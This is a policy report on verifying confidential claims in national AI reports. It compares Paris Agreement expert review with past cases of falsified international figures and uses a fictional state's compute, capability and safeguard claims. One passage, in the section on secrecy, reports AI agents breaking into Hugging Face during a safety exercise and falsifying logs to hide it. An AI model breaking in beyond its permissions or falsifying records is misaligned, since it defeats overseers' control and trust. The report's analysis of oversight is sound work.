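# Expert review of confidential information in national AI reports

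## What a national AI report would claim, and why parts of it are secret

A national AI report is a state's periodic account to other states of how it is carrying out its commitments on artificial intelligence, including what firms on its territory do. As of December 2026, no international agreement in force requires states to file one that covers the most advanced AI systems, though several treaties and talks are steps toward such a requirement. The idea comes from other fields, where governments already report regularly on their greenhouse gas emissions, nuclear material and chemical plants. In each field, they have had to settle who may check a report when part of the evidence is secret. This is harder for AI because a small number of private companies hold most of the important facts, and both the companies and their governments have reasons to keep those facts from foreign readers.

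The most likely design for such reporting is pledge-and-review. Each state sets its own commitment instead of accepting one set by treaty for all. It then reports periodically on what it has done, and other states or their experts examine the report and ask questions. The Paris Agreement on climate change works broadly like this. Governments find the design easy to join because states that fall short usually face no penalty. Any pressure to comply comes from publicity and from the next round of pledges, when each state can respond to how the others performed. That pressure works only if states believe each other's reports, because a government that suspects a rival of understating its AI programme has little reason to hold back its own.

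### Training runs, capabilities and safeguards

The claims in a national AI report would fall into three groups, and the evidence for each looks quite different.

Some claims would be about training runs, in which a developer makes a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is only a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, but it is convenient for pledges because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For instance, a state might promise to tell others about every run above a certain size.

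Capability claims describe what the finished model can do, including what it could do if somebody misused it. The evidence comes from capability evaluations, in which testers give the model questions or tasks, or compare how people perform with and without its help. The results depend on the test and on how hard the testers tried, because a model that fails a task under one set of instructions may succeed under another.

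A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model. Some safeguards limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitoring that detects suspicious accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy to run the model. A claim about a safeguard can go out of date quickly because a company can change a filter overnight, whereas the amount of compute used in a finished training run doesn't change.

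### Why firms and governments keep the details secret

The first reason is commercial value. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing both competition and safety. A rival with these details could estimate what the model had cost and avoid repeating some of OpenAI's failed experiments.

The second reason for secrecy is national security, as the chip trade shows. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, and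 that its own chip-makers were probably many years behind. If a Chinese national report gave the number and type of chips in the country's largest training run, the US could check that guess. The figures might also show where restricted chips are getting through. China would therefore have good reason to withhold them, whatever it had pledged.

Finally, some details would help a reader cause harm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A full account of such a break-in would describe the weakness that let the agents in, and readers could try to exploit it until the owners repaired it. The wording that gets a request past a misuse filter is sensitive for the same reason, as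 are a model's best answers in a test on biological weapons.

These reasons call for different precautions. A firm may let reviewers see its trade secrets if they do not work for a competitor and cannot pass the secrets on. If the worry is misuse, the number of readers matters more than who employs them. National security is the awkward case, because a review between states normally involves foreign experts, and they are the readers the government wants to keep out. A government can also cite security to hide an embarrassing result, and a reader who sees only the gap in the text cannot tell whether the security concern is real.

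### Ways of reporting, and what a check can establish

States have three main ways of handling secret material in a report. Under self-reporting, the reporting party writes and publishes its own account, and nobody is assigned to check it. The party protects its secrets by omitting them, and readers have to take the rest on trust. Under confidential expert review, named experts see unpublished material under secrecy rules and publish only their conclusions. Readers rely on the experts' competence and independence, and on how much the experts could see. Aggregated disclosure means publishing totals or pooled findings that don't reveal any single firm's or site's figure. For example, a state with ten AI developers might publish their combined training compute. States can also combine these methods, such as by having experts check each firm's figure in confidence before the government publishes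 the total.

Whichever method states choose, a report can be incorrect, meaning that something in it is false, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something the state should have reported. Suppose a government lists five large training runs and gives the right compute for each, but leaves out a sixth run at a site it did not mention. The list is correct but incomplete, and no amount of checking the first five runs will reveal the sixth. Reviewers can check correctness by looking for evidence about each statement in the report. To check completeness, they need another starting point, such as a record of chip sales or electricity use, that could lead them to a site or model missing from the report.

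It also matters how far a check went, and the word "verified" hides this. Three levels of confirmation are worth separating:

- A claim is *consistent* if the report agrees with itself. The parts add up to the total, and this year's figures fit last year's. Anybody can check this from the published text, but a careful liar can pass.
- A claim is *documented* if reviewers saw supporting records, such as computer logs, invoices or the results of a firm's own tests. Deceiving them now means forging records, or choosing which ones to show.
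- A claim is *measured* if reviewers obtained their own data, for instance by testing the model themselves. This gives the strongest evidence, and it asks the most of the state and the firm in access.

The levels apply to single claims, so one report may contain a measured claim about a safeguard and a claim about compute that is merely consistent. A claim can also reach a high level for correctness without any check on completeness. For example, inspectors can accurately meter one data centre without knowing that a second one exists.

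### The report of a fictional state

A fictional state, Norland, makes these distinctions easier to apply. Several AI developers operate there. Under a pledge-and-review agreement, its government has promised to disclose its largest training run, to watch for dangerous capabilities, and to see that developers protect the models they release. Its first national AI report contains three claims:

1. The largest training run on Norland's territory used 3.5×10^26 FLOP, on 100,000 chips over 100 days.
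2. No model on Norland's territory passes a stated threshold for biological-weapons capability.
3. Every deployed frontier model in Norland has a working misuse filter.

The number in the first claim is 350 million billion billion operations. For the second claim, Norland set the threshold in advance as a level of help towards making a biological weapon, and a model "passes" it by giving at least that much help. In the third claim, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a deployed model is one that people outside the developer can use.

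Norland publishes the three sentences but withholds the supporting details. It does not name the firm that carried out the run, because the firm objects, or the data centre that hosted it, because the defence ministry objects. It withholds the questions and answers from the biological tests, which could help somebody build a weapon, and gives little detail about how the filters work, since that would help people get around them. Because the three claims use the words "largest", "no" and "every", they cover the whole of Norland's territory, so checking them means checking that nothing has been left out as well as that the reported facts are correct.

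### Reporting between states in December 2026

No real government is required to write a report like Norland's. The closest requirement is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty on AI, with a review mechanism for tracking compliance. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors. The article leaves the format and process to the conference, so it is still undecided whether anybody would examine confidential material.

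Article 3 excludes much of what interests other governments about advanced AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and it generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run normally takes place before release, so Norland could probably leave its first claim out of an Article 24 report without breaking any rule.

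The convention gives parties more leeway over private companies than over public authorities. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or to address the risks by other measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that the EU and Norway have declared that they will apply those obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Two parties' reports could therefore cover quite different subjects. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for private firms and national security to weaken the treaty. He attributes them to a negotiating bargain in which the United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, and many EU governments valued wide membership above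 strict text.

The reporting duty does not yet bind anyone because the convention is not in force. In October 2026 the Dutch record listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth. The EU is not a member of the Council, so all three member ratifications are still needed. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027, and its first reports could arrive as late as 2029. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

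The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither collects national reports of this kind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and summarise it for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's mandate excludes military AI and gives its members no right to see unpublished company or government records. The panel can tell states what the research literature shows about dangerous capabilities in general, but it cannot find out whether Norland's second claim is true.

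The United States and China, home to many of the leading developers, held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one uses "AI" and "in November 2026".

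An incident channel would be a narrow form of reporting between states, since a government would use it only after something had gone wrong. Much about it is unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

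Bessent had a wider agenda for the November exchange. In a 10 November speech covered in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but it would fall short of a national report because each government would learn how the other tests models, but not necessarily what the tests found. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. An agreed list of such duties would at least give the two governments something specific to report on.

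The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November shows what happens without one. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's own account, in The Straits Times, uses both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Xi spoke more generally of ensuring "that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A reviewer would not know which of these promises to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

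UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, said that the exchange due by November was scheduled for 27 November and that preparations were going ahead within the two countries' trade consultations. That report is the only source for the date, and it is uncertain whether the delegations met.

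## How the Paris Agreement's expert review handles confidential data

The Paris Agreement is a good example of pledge-and-review because nearly every state has joined it and its reporting rules already allow for business and military secrets. Governments adopted the agreement in 2015. Each country's climate pledge is called its nationally determined contribution. Every two years, the country submits a biennial transparency report, which lists its greenhouse gas emissions and describes its progress towards the pledge. Developed countries also report the money, technology and training they give to poorer ones. An international team of experts then examines the report in a process called technical expert review.

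The rules are in the *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement builds. The UNFCCC secretariat organises the reviews. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, although the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

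### A review from start to finish

Governments nominate experts to a roster, and intergovernmental organisations can add names. Experts must complete a training programme before they join a team, and they serve in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian official on a team does not represent Brazil. For each report, the secretariat assembles a team with the skills it needs, including a specialist for each important source of emissions. Two lead reviewers run the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

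Most of the work takes place around a single "review week", with deadlines on either side of it:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Secretariat and country agree the date of the review week | At least 14 weeks before it |
| Secretariat chooses the team | At least 10 weeks before it |
| Team sends its first questions | At least 4 weeks before it |
| Team gives the country its draft findings | End of the review week |
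| Team sends the country a draft report | Within 2 months of the review week |
| Country comments on the draft | Within 1 month (3 months for developing countries that need it) |
| Team completes the final report | Within 1 month of receiving the comments |

The team should finish within 12 months of the start of the process, and the secretariat then publishes the report on its website.

The team can ask for more information before or during the review week, and the country should make every reasonable effort to reply within two weeks. The country has a duty to cooperate, but under the rules the experts have no power to search a ministry's files or enter a factory, and they need the country's consent to visit. A country's first report normally calls for an in-country review, but developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralized one, in which the team works from a single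 location and may cover several countries. For some later reports, each expert can work from home.

The findings take the form of "areas of improvement". The team issues a recommendation if a country has missed a mandatory requirement and an encouragement if it has missed an optional one, and neither carries a penalty. For example, a country that leaves out the standard emissions tables gets a recommendation, while one that skips an advisable cross-check on its fuel figures gets an encouragement.

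### What reviewers may not judge

Paragraph 148 of the rules requires reviews to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Under paragraph 149, reviewers may not make political judgments or assess whether a country's pledge, domestic policies, or support for other countries is adequate. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet some rules in full may follow looser versions, and reviewers may not question a country's decision that it needs to do so.

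If a country pledges to cut its emissions by 2% when it could easily manage 20%, the review team can report whether emissions are falling in line with the pledge, but it cannot call the pledge weak. Governments were probably more willing to accept foreign reviewers on these terms, since the reviewers can criticize only the quality of their reporting and their progress on their own pledges.

Other governments have more freedom. Once the review report is out, they can send the country written questions and then ask more in a session that anyone can watch online. The country may reply that a question is out of scope. According to Michael Holder of BusinessGreen, a green economy news site, a record 37 countries presented their first reports at one round of UN meetings in Germany.

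The agreement's compliance committee can also consider poor reporting, but it has no power to punish countries either. At a meeting in May 2026, lead reviewers discussed how their findings could help the committee decide what counts as "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) show that the committee was still working out its criteria two years after the first reviews.

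### Who may see confidential figures

Countries must report their emissions in as much detail as possible, gas by gas and source by source, but they may combine figures where necessary to protect confidential business or military information. For example, if a country has only one aluminium smelter, its national figure for perfluorocarbons (a group of powerful greenhouse gases) from aluminium production is that smelter's own figure. A competitor could use it to estimate how much metal the plant makes or how efficiently it runs. The government can therefore enter "C", for confidential, in place of the figure in the emissions table and count the gases in a broader total.

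"C", for confidential, is one of five codes that countries use when a cell has no number. The others mean that the activity does not occur in the country, that it occurs but does not emit the gas, that nobody has estimated the emissions, or that the emissions appear elsewhere in the tables. A reader can use the codes to tell confidential data from a gap in the data, but still has to trust that the government chose the right code.

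Reviewers can ask to see a number that a country has reported as "C" (confidential). The code of practice in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025), which the secretariat updated in August of that year, makes access voluntary, so the country can refuse. The country also decides what is confidential. It should give its grounds, such as a national law on business secrets, but neither the secretariat nor the experts can overrule it. This leaves the problem of false claims of confidentiality largely unsolved, since a sceptical review team can only ask the country for its reasons.

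A country that shares confidential data has more control over it in an in-country review than in a centralized or desk review. During an in-country review, officials can keep the documents and let the team read them under supervision, following national security procedures. The team may write a summary of the discussion for the record, leaving out anything confidential. The secretariat prefers this arrangement because it keeps sensitive material out of UN computer systems. In a centralized or desk review, the country must send the data through the secretariat's electronic system if it wants the experts to see it. A country that chooses a review in Bonn to avoid hosting foreign experts therefore gives up some control over any confidential data it shares.

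Experts see confidential material on a "need to know" basis and lose access when the review ends. They may not copy it or keep it in their own files. The secretariat logs each item in a Confidential Assets Register, which records the year, the country, the subject and the category of information. Even after 20 years, when the secretariat would normally open such files, confidential material stays closed unless the country agrees to release it. None of it may appear in the published review report.

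In the smelter example, the team might sit in a ministry office and read the plant's annual output and its emissions per tonne of metal. It could multiply the two, compare the result with the hidden figure, and check that the broader total includes that figure. The published report could then state that the government had used an accepted method, without giving any of the numbers. The smelter's emissions would be documented, in the sense used in the previous section.

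Each expert signs an agreement before taking part and declares any conflict of interest. The code's example of a conflict is an expert who helped prepare the report under review. It does not mention experts who work for a rival government or a competing company, though its general wording about personal interests might cover some of them. This gap is tolerable when the confidential information is a smelter's output, but it would be serious if the information were the design of a large training run and the expert's employer were trying to build something similar.

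An expert who breaks the agreement loses their place on the review, and the secretariat bans them from future ones. The code also warns of personal liability and possible legal consequences. Experts have no legal immunity unless the country under review agrees to it, so in principle that country could pursue a leaker through its own courts if the leaker were within reach. The secretariat's own penalty is mild. Losing an occasional reviewing job might deter someone from leaking factory statistics, but it is unlikely to matter much to a person whose government or employer badly wants the information.

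Outsiders also have little way to tell how well the arrangement works. The code does not require the secretariat to publish the register or to count how often countries refuse a request. If a published report contains no comment on a "C", the team may have seen the figure and found it sound, or it may never have asked to see it. An AI agreement could easily fix this by having reviewers state, for each confidential item, whether they asked for it and whether they saw it.

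### The first cycle of reviews

The UNFCCC's list of reviews of the first transparency reports, dated 19 May 2026, has 82 entries, of which 65 were in-country reviews and 17 were centralized. Four of the centralized reviews took place together in Kigali, Rwanda, as the first group review for least developed countries, and the other 13 were in Bonn.

China's review was held in Bonn on 15–19 September 2025. Brazil, Indonesia, Argentina and Pakistan also had their reviews there. The list does not explain the choice of format or record whether any country shared confidential data. If China did, the code of practice required the data to go through the secretariat's electronic system. The United States is not on the list. The two countries that matter most for a future AI agreement have therefore given little evidence that they would let foreign experts read sensitive documents in their own territory.

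Even so, 65 in-country reviews in about two years is a considerable achievement. The hosts included Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Republic of Korea and South Africa. Countries will routinely accept visits from foreign experts, at least when the subject is emissions and the experts cannot punish them.

Finding enough experts has been harder. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), on the review of biennial transparency reports (BTRs), counted 44 teams and 335 expert places by the end of September 2025, or about 7.6 per team. The secretariat said it had met the rules on team composition only "to the extent possible". A growing number of experts from developed countries were turning down invitations because they lacked funding or were too busy with their normal jobs.

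The reports have also been slow to appear. By the same date, experts had completed 40 review weeks, 32 of them by May, but the secretariat had published only 11 reports. Under the timetable in the rules, about 20 should have been out by the end of September, even if every developing country had taken the full three months to comment. The secretariat has since published more, including its *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Cuba, whose review week was in May 2026.

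Money was still short in 2026. The lead reviewers who met that May praised improvements made "despite financial constraints" and noted that the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depended on extra funding. A draft of their conclusions also asked developed countries to keep paying for their own experts, and all governments to release experts from other duties for the whole review, including writing the report. Countries had submitted 110 reports by September 2025, so at least 28 were still waiting for a review when the secretariat issued its list in May 2026. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026.

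These shortages exist even though the field has decades of practice, a training programme and a large pool of government specialists. An AI review would start without most of this. Many of the people who understand large training runs well enough to question a developer probably work for one, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them.

### How reviewers test an emissions figure

Reviewers can say something useful about emissions because countries have agreed how to calculate them. All countries must use guidelines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, published in 2006. The basic method multiplies an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases:

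emissions = activity × emission factor

By the IPCC's standard values, burning a million tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal emits about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a country reports burning that much coal but emitting only 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, reviewers know that the difference needs explaining. The country may have an unusual type of coal or may have made a mistake.

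The IPCC methods come in three tiers. Tier 1 uses standard international factors, tier 2 generally uses factors specific to the country, and tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements from individual plants. Countries should make every effort to use the higher tiers for their most important sources, although they may fall back on tier 1 if they lack resources and explain this in the report. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) tells reviewers how to respond when they find tier 1 where they expected something better:

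- If the country has already explained in its report that it lacked resources, the team encourages it to improve.
- If the country explains this only when the team asks, and provides documents, the team also recommends putting the explanation in the report.
- If the country offers no explanation, the team recommends that it use a suitable method or give its reasons for not doing so.

The team does not calculate a better figure of its own in any of these cases. The process improves a country's methods over several rounds of reporting, rather than finding out what its emissions were in a given year.

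Agreed methods help with completeness too. The IPCC guidelines contain a long list of possible sources, so reviewers can go down it and ask about anything missing. A country may leave a small source unestimated, but only if it is likely to be below 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower, and all such sources together must stay below 0.1%. (Developing countries can use higher limits.)

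Countries should also calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel in two ways. One adds up the fuel burned by power stations, factories, vehicles and other users. The other, known as the reference approach, starts from the country's total fuel supply, based on production, imports, exports and changes in stocks. If a government leaves a large coal plant out of its list of users, the coal may still appear in the supply figures, which gives reviewers a separate starting point for checking completeness. Chip sales might do the same for AI. However, both sets of figures come from the same government, which could alter both to hide a plant, though imports are harder to disguise because the exporting country keeps its own records.

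Even detailed methods can be ambiguous. The IPCC guidelines call the nitrous oxide released after wastewater flows into rivers or the sea "indirect" emissions, while the Paris rules exclude certain "indirect" nitrous oxide emissions from national totals. Reviewers needed guidance confirming that the word had two meanings and that countries were right to include the wastewater emissions in their totals. A national AI report would raise similar questions, such as whether a model's later fine-tuning is part of the same training run.

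Technical expert review can establish that an emissions figure is consistent and, when a country opens its records, that the records support it. It does not check the figure by measurement because reviewers collect no data of their own, although scientists outside the process can sometimes measure gases in the atmosphere.

### When there is no agreed method

The Paris reports also contain claims with no standard method behind them, and reviewers have found these harder to handle. Countries choose their own indicators of progress towards their pledges, ranging from total emissions to hectares of new forest. The UN Climate Change news item *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) acknowledges that this variety has led teams to review progress in different ways. The lead reviewers have responded with common guidance, much of which has teams rely on the country's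 own statement.

In their reports, countries must focus on the policies that have the most effect on their emissions. Under the UNFCCC guidance, if a country states that all the policies in its report meet this requirement, the review team should accept the statement unless there is clear evidence against it. Some countries have also made pledges that apply only under certain conditions, such as receiving enough foreign aid. Under the lead reviewers' 2026 conclusions, the country itself states whether those conditions were met. If it says they were not, the team normally does not assess progress towards the conditional target.

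This is a reasonable way to keep a cooperative process moving, and reviewers would struggle to do otherwise without a standard to apply. But the same team can closely examine reported nitrous oxide emissions from wastewater and accept a broad statement about a country's entire climate policy, because its scrutiny of a claim depends heavily on whether experts agreed beforehand how to test it.

For Norland, the fictional state from the previous section, a Paris-style review would be most useful for checking the claim about training compute. Reviewers could multiply the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip, much as they multiply the amount of coal burned by its emission factor. States would still have to agree on standard values, particularly for the share of a chip's maximum speed that developers achieve in practice, and on what counts as a single run.

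Norland's claim that no model exceeds its threshold for biological-weapons capability would be much harder to review in this way. The team could check that Norland had named a threshold, described its tests and explained any change since the last report. If Norland agreed, experts could also read the test results in a government office. But with no agreed test, they would have no standard to compare those results with, and a rule like paragraph 149 could stop them from saying the threshold was too high. If they followed the Paris guidance on policies, they would accept Norland's statement unless they had clear evidence against it, and Norland and its developers would hold most of the evidence.

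The claim that every deployed frontier model has a working misuse filter has the same difficulty, because "working" could mean that the filter blocks most dangerous requests from ordinary users or that it holds up against skilled attackers. Until states define the word and agree on a test for it, a team could confirm that developers had described their filters and that the government had collected the descriptions, but not that the filters stopped anybody.

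## False figures in international reporting and how they were found

Reviewers under the Paris Agreement rely mainly on records that the government under review chooses to show them, and a dishonest government can forge or withhold those. Other fields show how false or doubtful figures come to light anyway. Six cases have enough documentation to compare: Soviet whale catches, Greece's budget deficit, the World Bank's ranking of business regulations, emissions of a banned gas, economic growth in autocracies, and China's fish catches. (Arms control adds others, such as false Soviet declarations about biological weapons and North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration.)

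### Soviet whaling

In 1946 the Soviet Union signed the international whaling convention, which required fleets to report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. The convention's governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), limited the catch. From 1948, Soviet fleets killed far more whales than they declared, including fully protected species.

In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists to estimate the true catch at 534,119 whales. They estimate that 178,726 of these, about a third, were never reported to the IWC, though a table in the paper gives a slightly lower figure of 177,130. The reports for some species were almost entirely false. In the Antarctic, the fleets declared 2,710 humpback whales but killed 48,721.

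The overall shortfall understates the deception because the fleets also declared whales they had not caught. Their Antarctic returns list about 8,000 too many fin whales, for reasons that are still unclear. The fleets also lied about size and sex in the North Pacific, where they reported catching mostly male sperm whales while killing large numbers of undersized females. The IWC concluded that hunters were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged them to kill more of the already badly depleted females.

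Soviet economic planning created the motive. Planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews who met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. The output of a good year often became the next year's target. At least some officials knew about the violations, since government inspectors on one fleet recorded in 1966 that 73.1% of its catch was taken in violation of the rules.

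Foreign scientists also had warnings. Humpback populations off eastern Australia and Oceania collapsed in the early 1960s. Soviet fleets returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, claiming to have found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. In other countries' data, the catch for a given amount of hunting fell as whales became scarcer, but the Soviet data showed no such pattern. A committee of outside experts therefore left most of the Soviet figures out of its analysis. Nobody formally objected at the IWC, partly because members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations.

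Norway proposed international observers on whaling fleets in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japanese help, delayed the scheme until 1972. Even then, Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers and Japanese fleets carried Soviet ones. Some illegal catches continued with the observers' knowledge, while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan.

Ivashchenko and Clapham date the exposure of the fraud to 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and 46 years after the false returns began. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov described it to 1,500 scientists, and the introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, calls this a national confession. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) credits Soviet biologists who had preserved secret records from the period. Without those records, researchers could have shown that the official figures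 were wrong, but they would have struggled to replace them.

### Insiders in Athens and Washington

A change of government can expose false figures, much as a whistleblower can. In April 2009, Greece predicted a budget deficit for that year of 3.7% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces). In October, a newly elected government raised the estimate to 12.5%. Part of the gap came from a forecasting error, as an EU official pointed out in a report by ForexLive (2010). But according to the Financial Times' *Greece condemned for falsifying data*, the new government also raised the reported deficit for 2008, a year that was already over, from 5% to 7.7%.

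The old government had reasons to prefer the lower figures, since EU rules limited deficits to 3% of GDP and an election was coming. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) criticised poor methods and also described "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", as quoted in EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010).

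Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, placed a general reservation on the Greek data, citing "significant uncertainties", and had still not validated the figures in early 2010, according to an EU Council decision published by EUR-Lex. Paris reviewers cannot place such a reservation. By April Eurostat put the 2009 deficit at 13.6%, but this figure was provisional because it did not yet reflect certain financial contracts with Goldman Sachs that were meant to conceal government debt. Greece sent Eurostat another set of figures in November 2010, after officials had visited to examine its methods, according to a European Parliament summary.

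The false figures in the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report originated within the Bank itself. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Machen, Jones and colleagues, lawyers hired by the Bank, examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition (*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, 2021). The 2018 edition ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. The Bank's leaders had a motive, because they were asking China and other member governments for more capital at the time.

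The seven places came from small adjustments to scores, some of which had a technical excuse. Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, approved changes that investigators said "could be justified in light of differing expert opinions". She rejects the findings about her role.

Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, questioned the report's data on Chile in January 2018. He resigned 12 days later, and the issue then went away for more than two years, according to the Center for Global Development. In June 2020, staff reported the irregularities internally. The Bank paused the next edition and, according to the World Bank (2021), ordered a series of reviews and audits. It discontinued the report in September 2021. By then, the lawyers had reviewed some 80,000 documents, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing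 Business rankings due to data irregularities*, and had found that people on the *Doing Business* team feared retaliation.

An AI review body would be open to the same kind of pressure, since the states with the most to hide might also fund it. It could protect itself by keeping every draft of a finding and recording who made each change and why.

### A banned gas and the lights of autocracies

Some false reports contradict measurements that outsiders can take without permission. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. They report their production to a UN secretariat, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as the foam empties.

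Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, tested this against air samples from remote sites. Their method starts from simple accounting:

yearly change in the atmosphere = emissions − natural destruction

CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere. If it keeps breaking down at the same rate but its concentration falls more slowly, somebody must be emitting more. Between 2002 and 2012, the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017, it fell by only 1.0 a year. The team calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000.

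Other measurements gave clues to where the gas was coming from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a source in the north. After 2012, air with extra CFC-11 began to arrive at an observatory in Hawaii together with industrial gases from eastern Asia.

The team considered innocent explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could account for at most half of the calculated increase. Demolition of old buildings might release gas from foam, but to explain the increase, the share of stored gas escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years, with a large jump after 2012, which seemed improbable. The remaining explanation was unreported new production. Rigby, in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, notes that later data supported the result. Scientists have since traced much of the increase to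 eastern China, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019.

The air samples couldn't identify a factory or show whether any government knew about it. The producers presumably wanted to sell a cheap chemical, and they could have deceived a government into reporting zero in good faith. The same could easily happen in a national AI report, because the state would depend on what firms told it.

The evidence on economic growth is much less direct. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the GDP figures that governments report with the night-time light that satellites record. The two should grow together, because more economic activity usually means more light. For the same growth in light, autocracies tend to report more GDP growth than democracies do.

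He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. By that estimate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would, on average, report 5.4%. The figure describes autocracies as a group, so it cannot establish that any particular government lied.

Martinez tested whether the make-up of autocracies' economies, their urbanisation or their electricity use could explain the gap, and found that they did not (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). The gap also grew when governments had more reason to exaggerate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier draft, mentions years of low growth, the run-up to elections, and the period after a country became ineligible for foreign aid and no longer benefited from looking poor.

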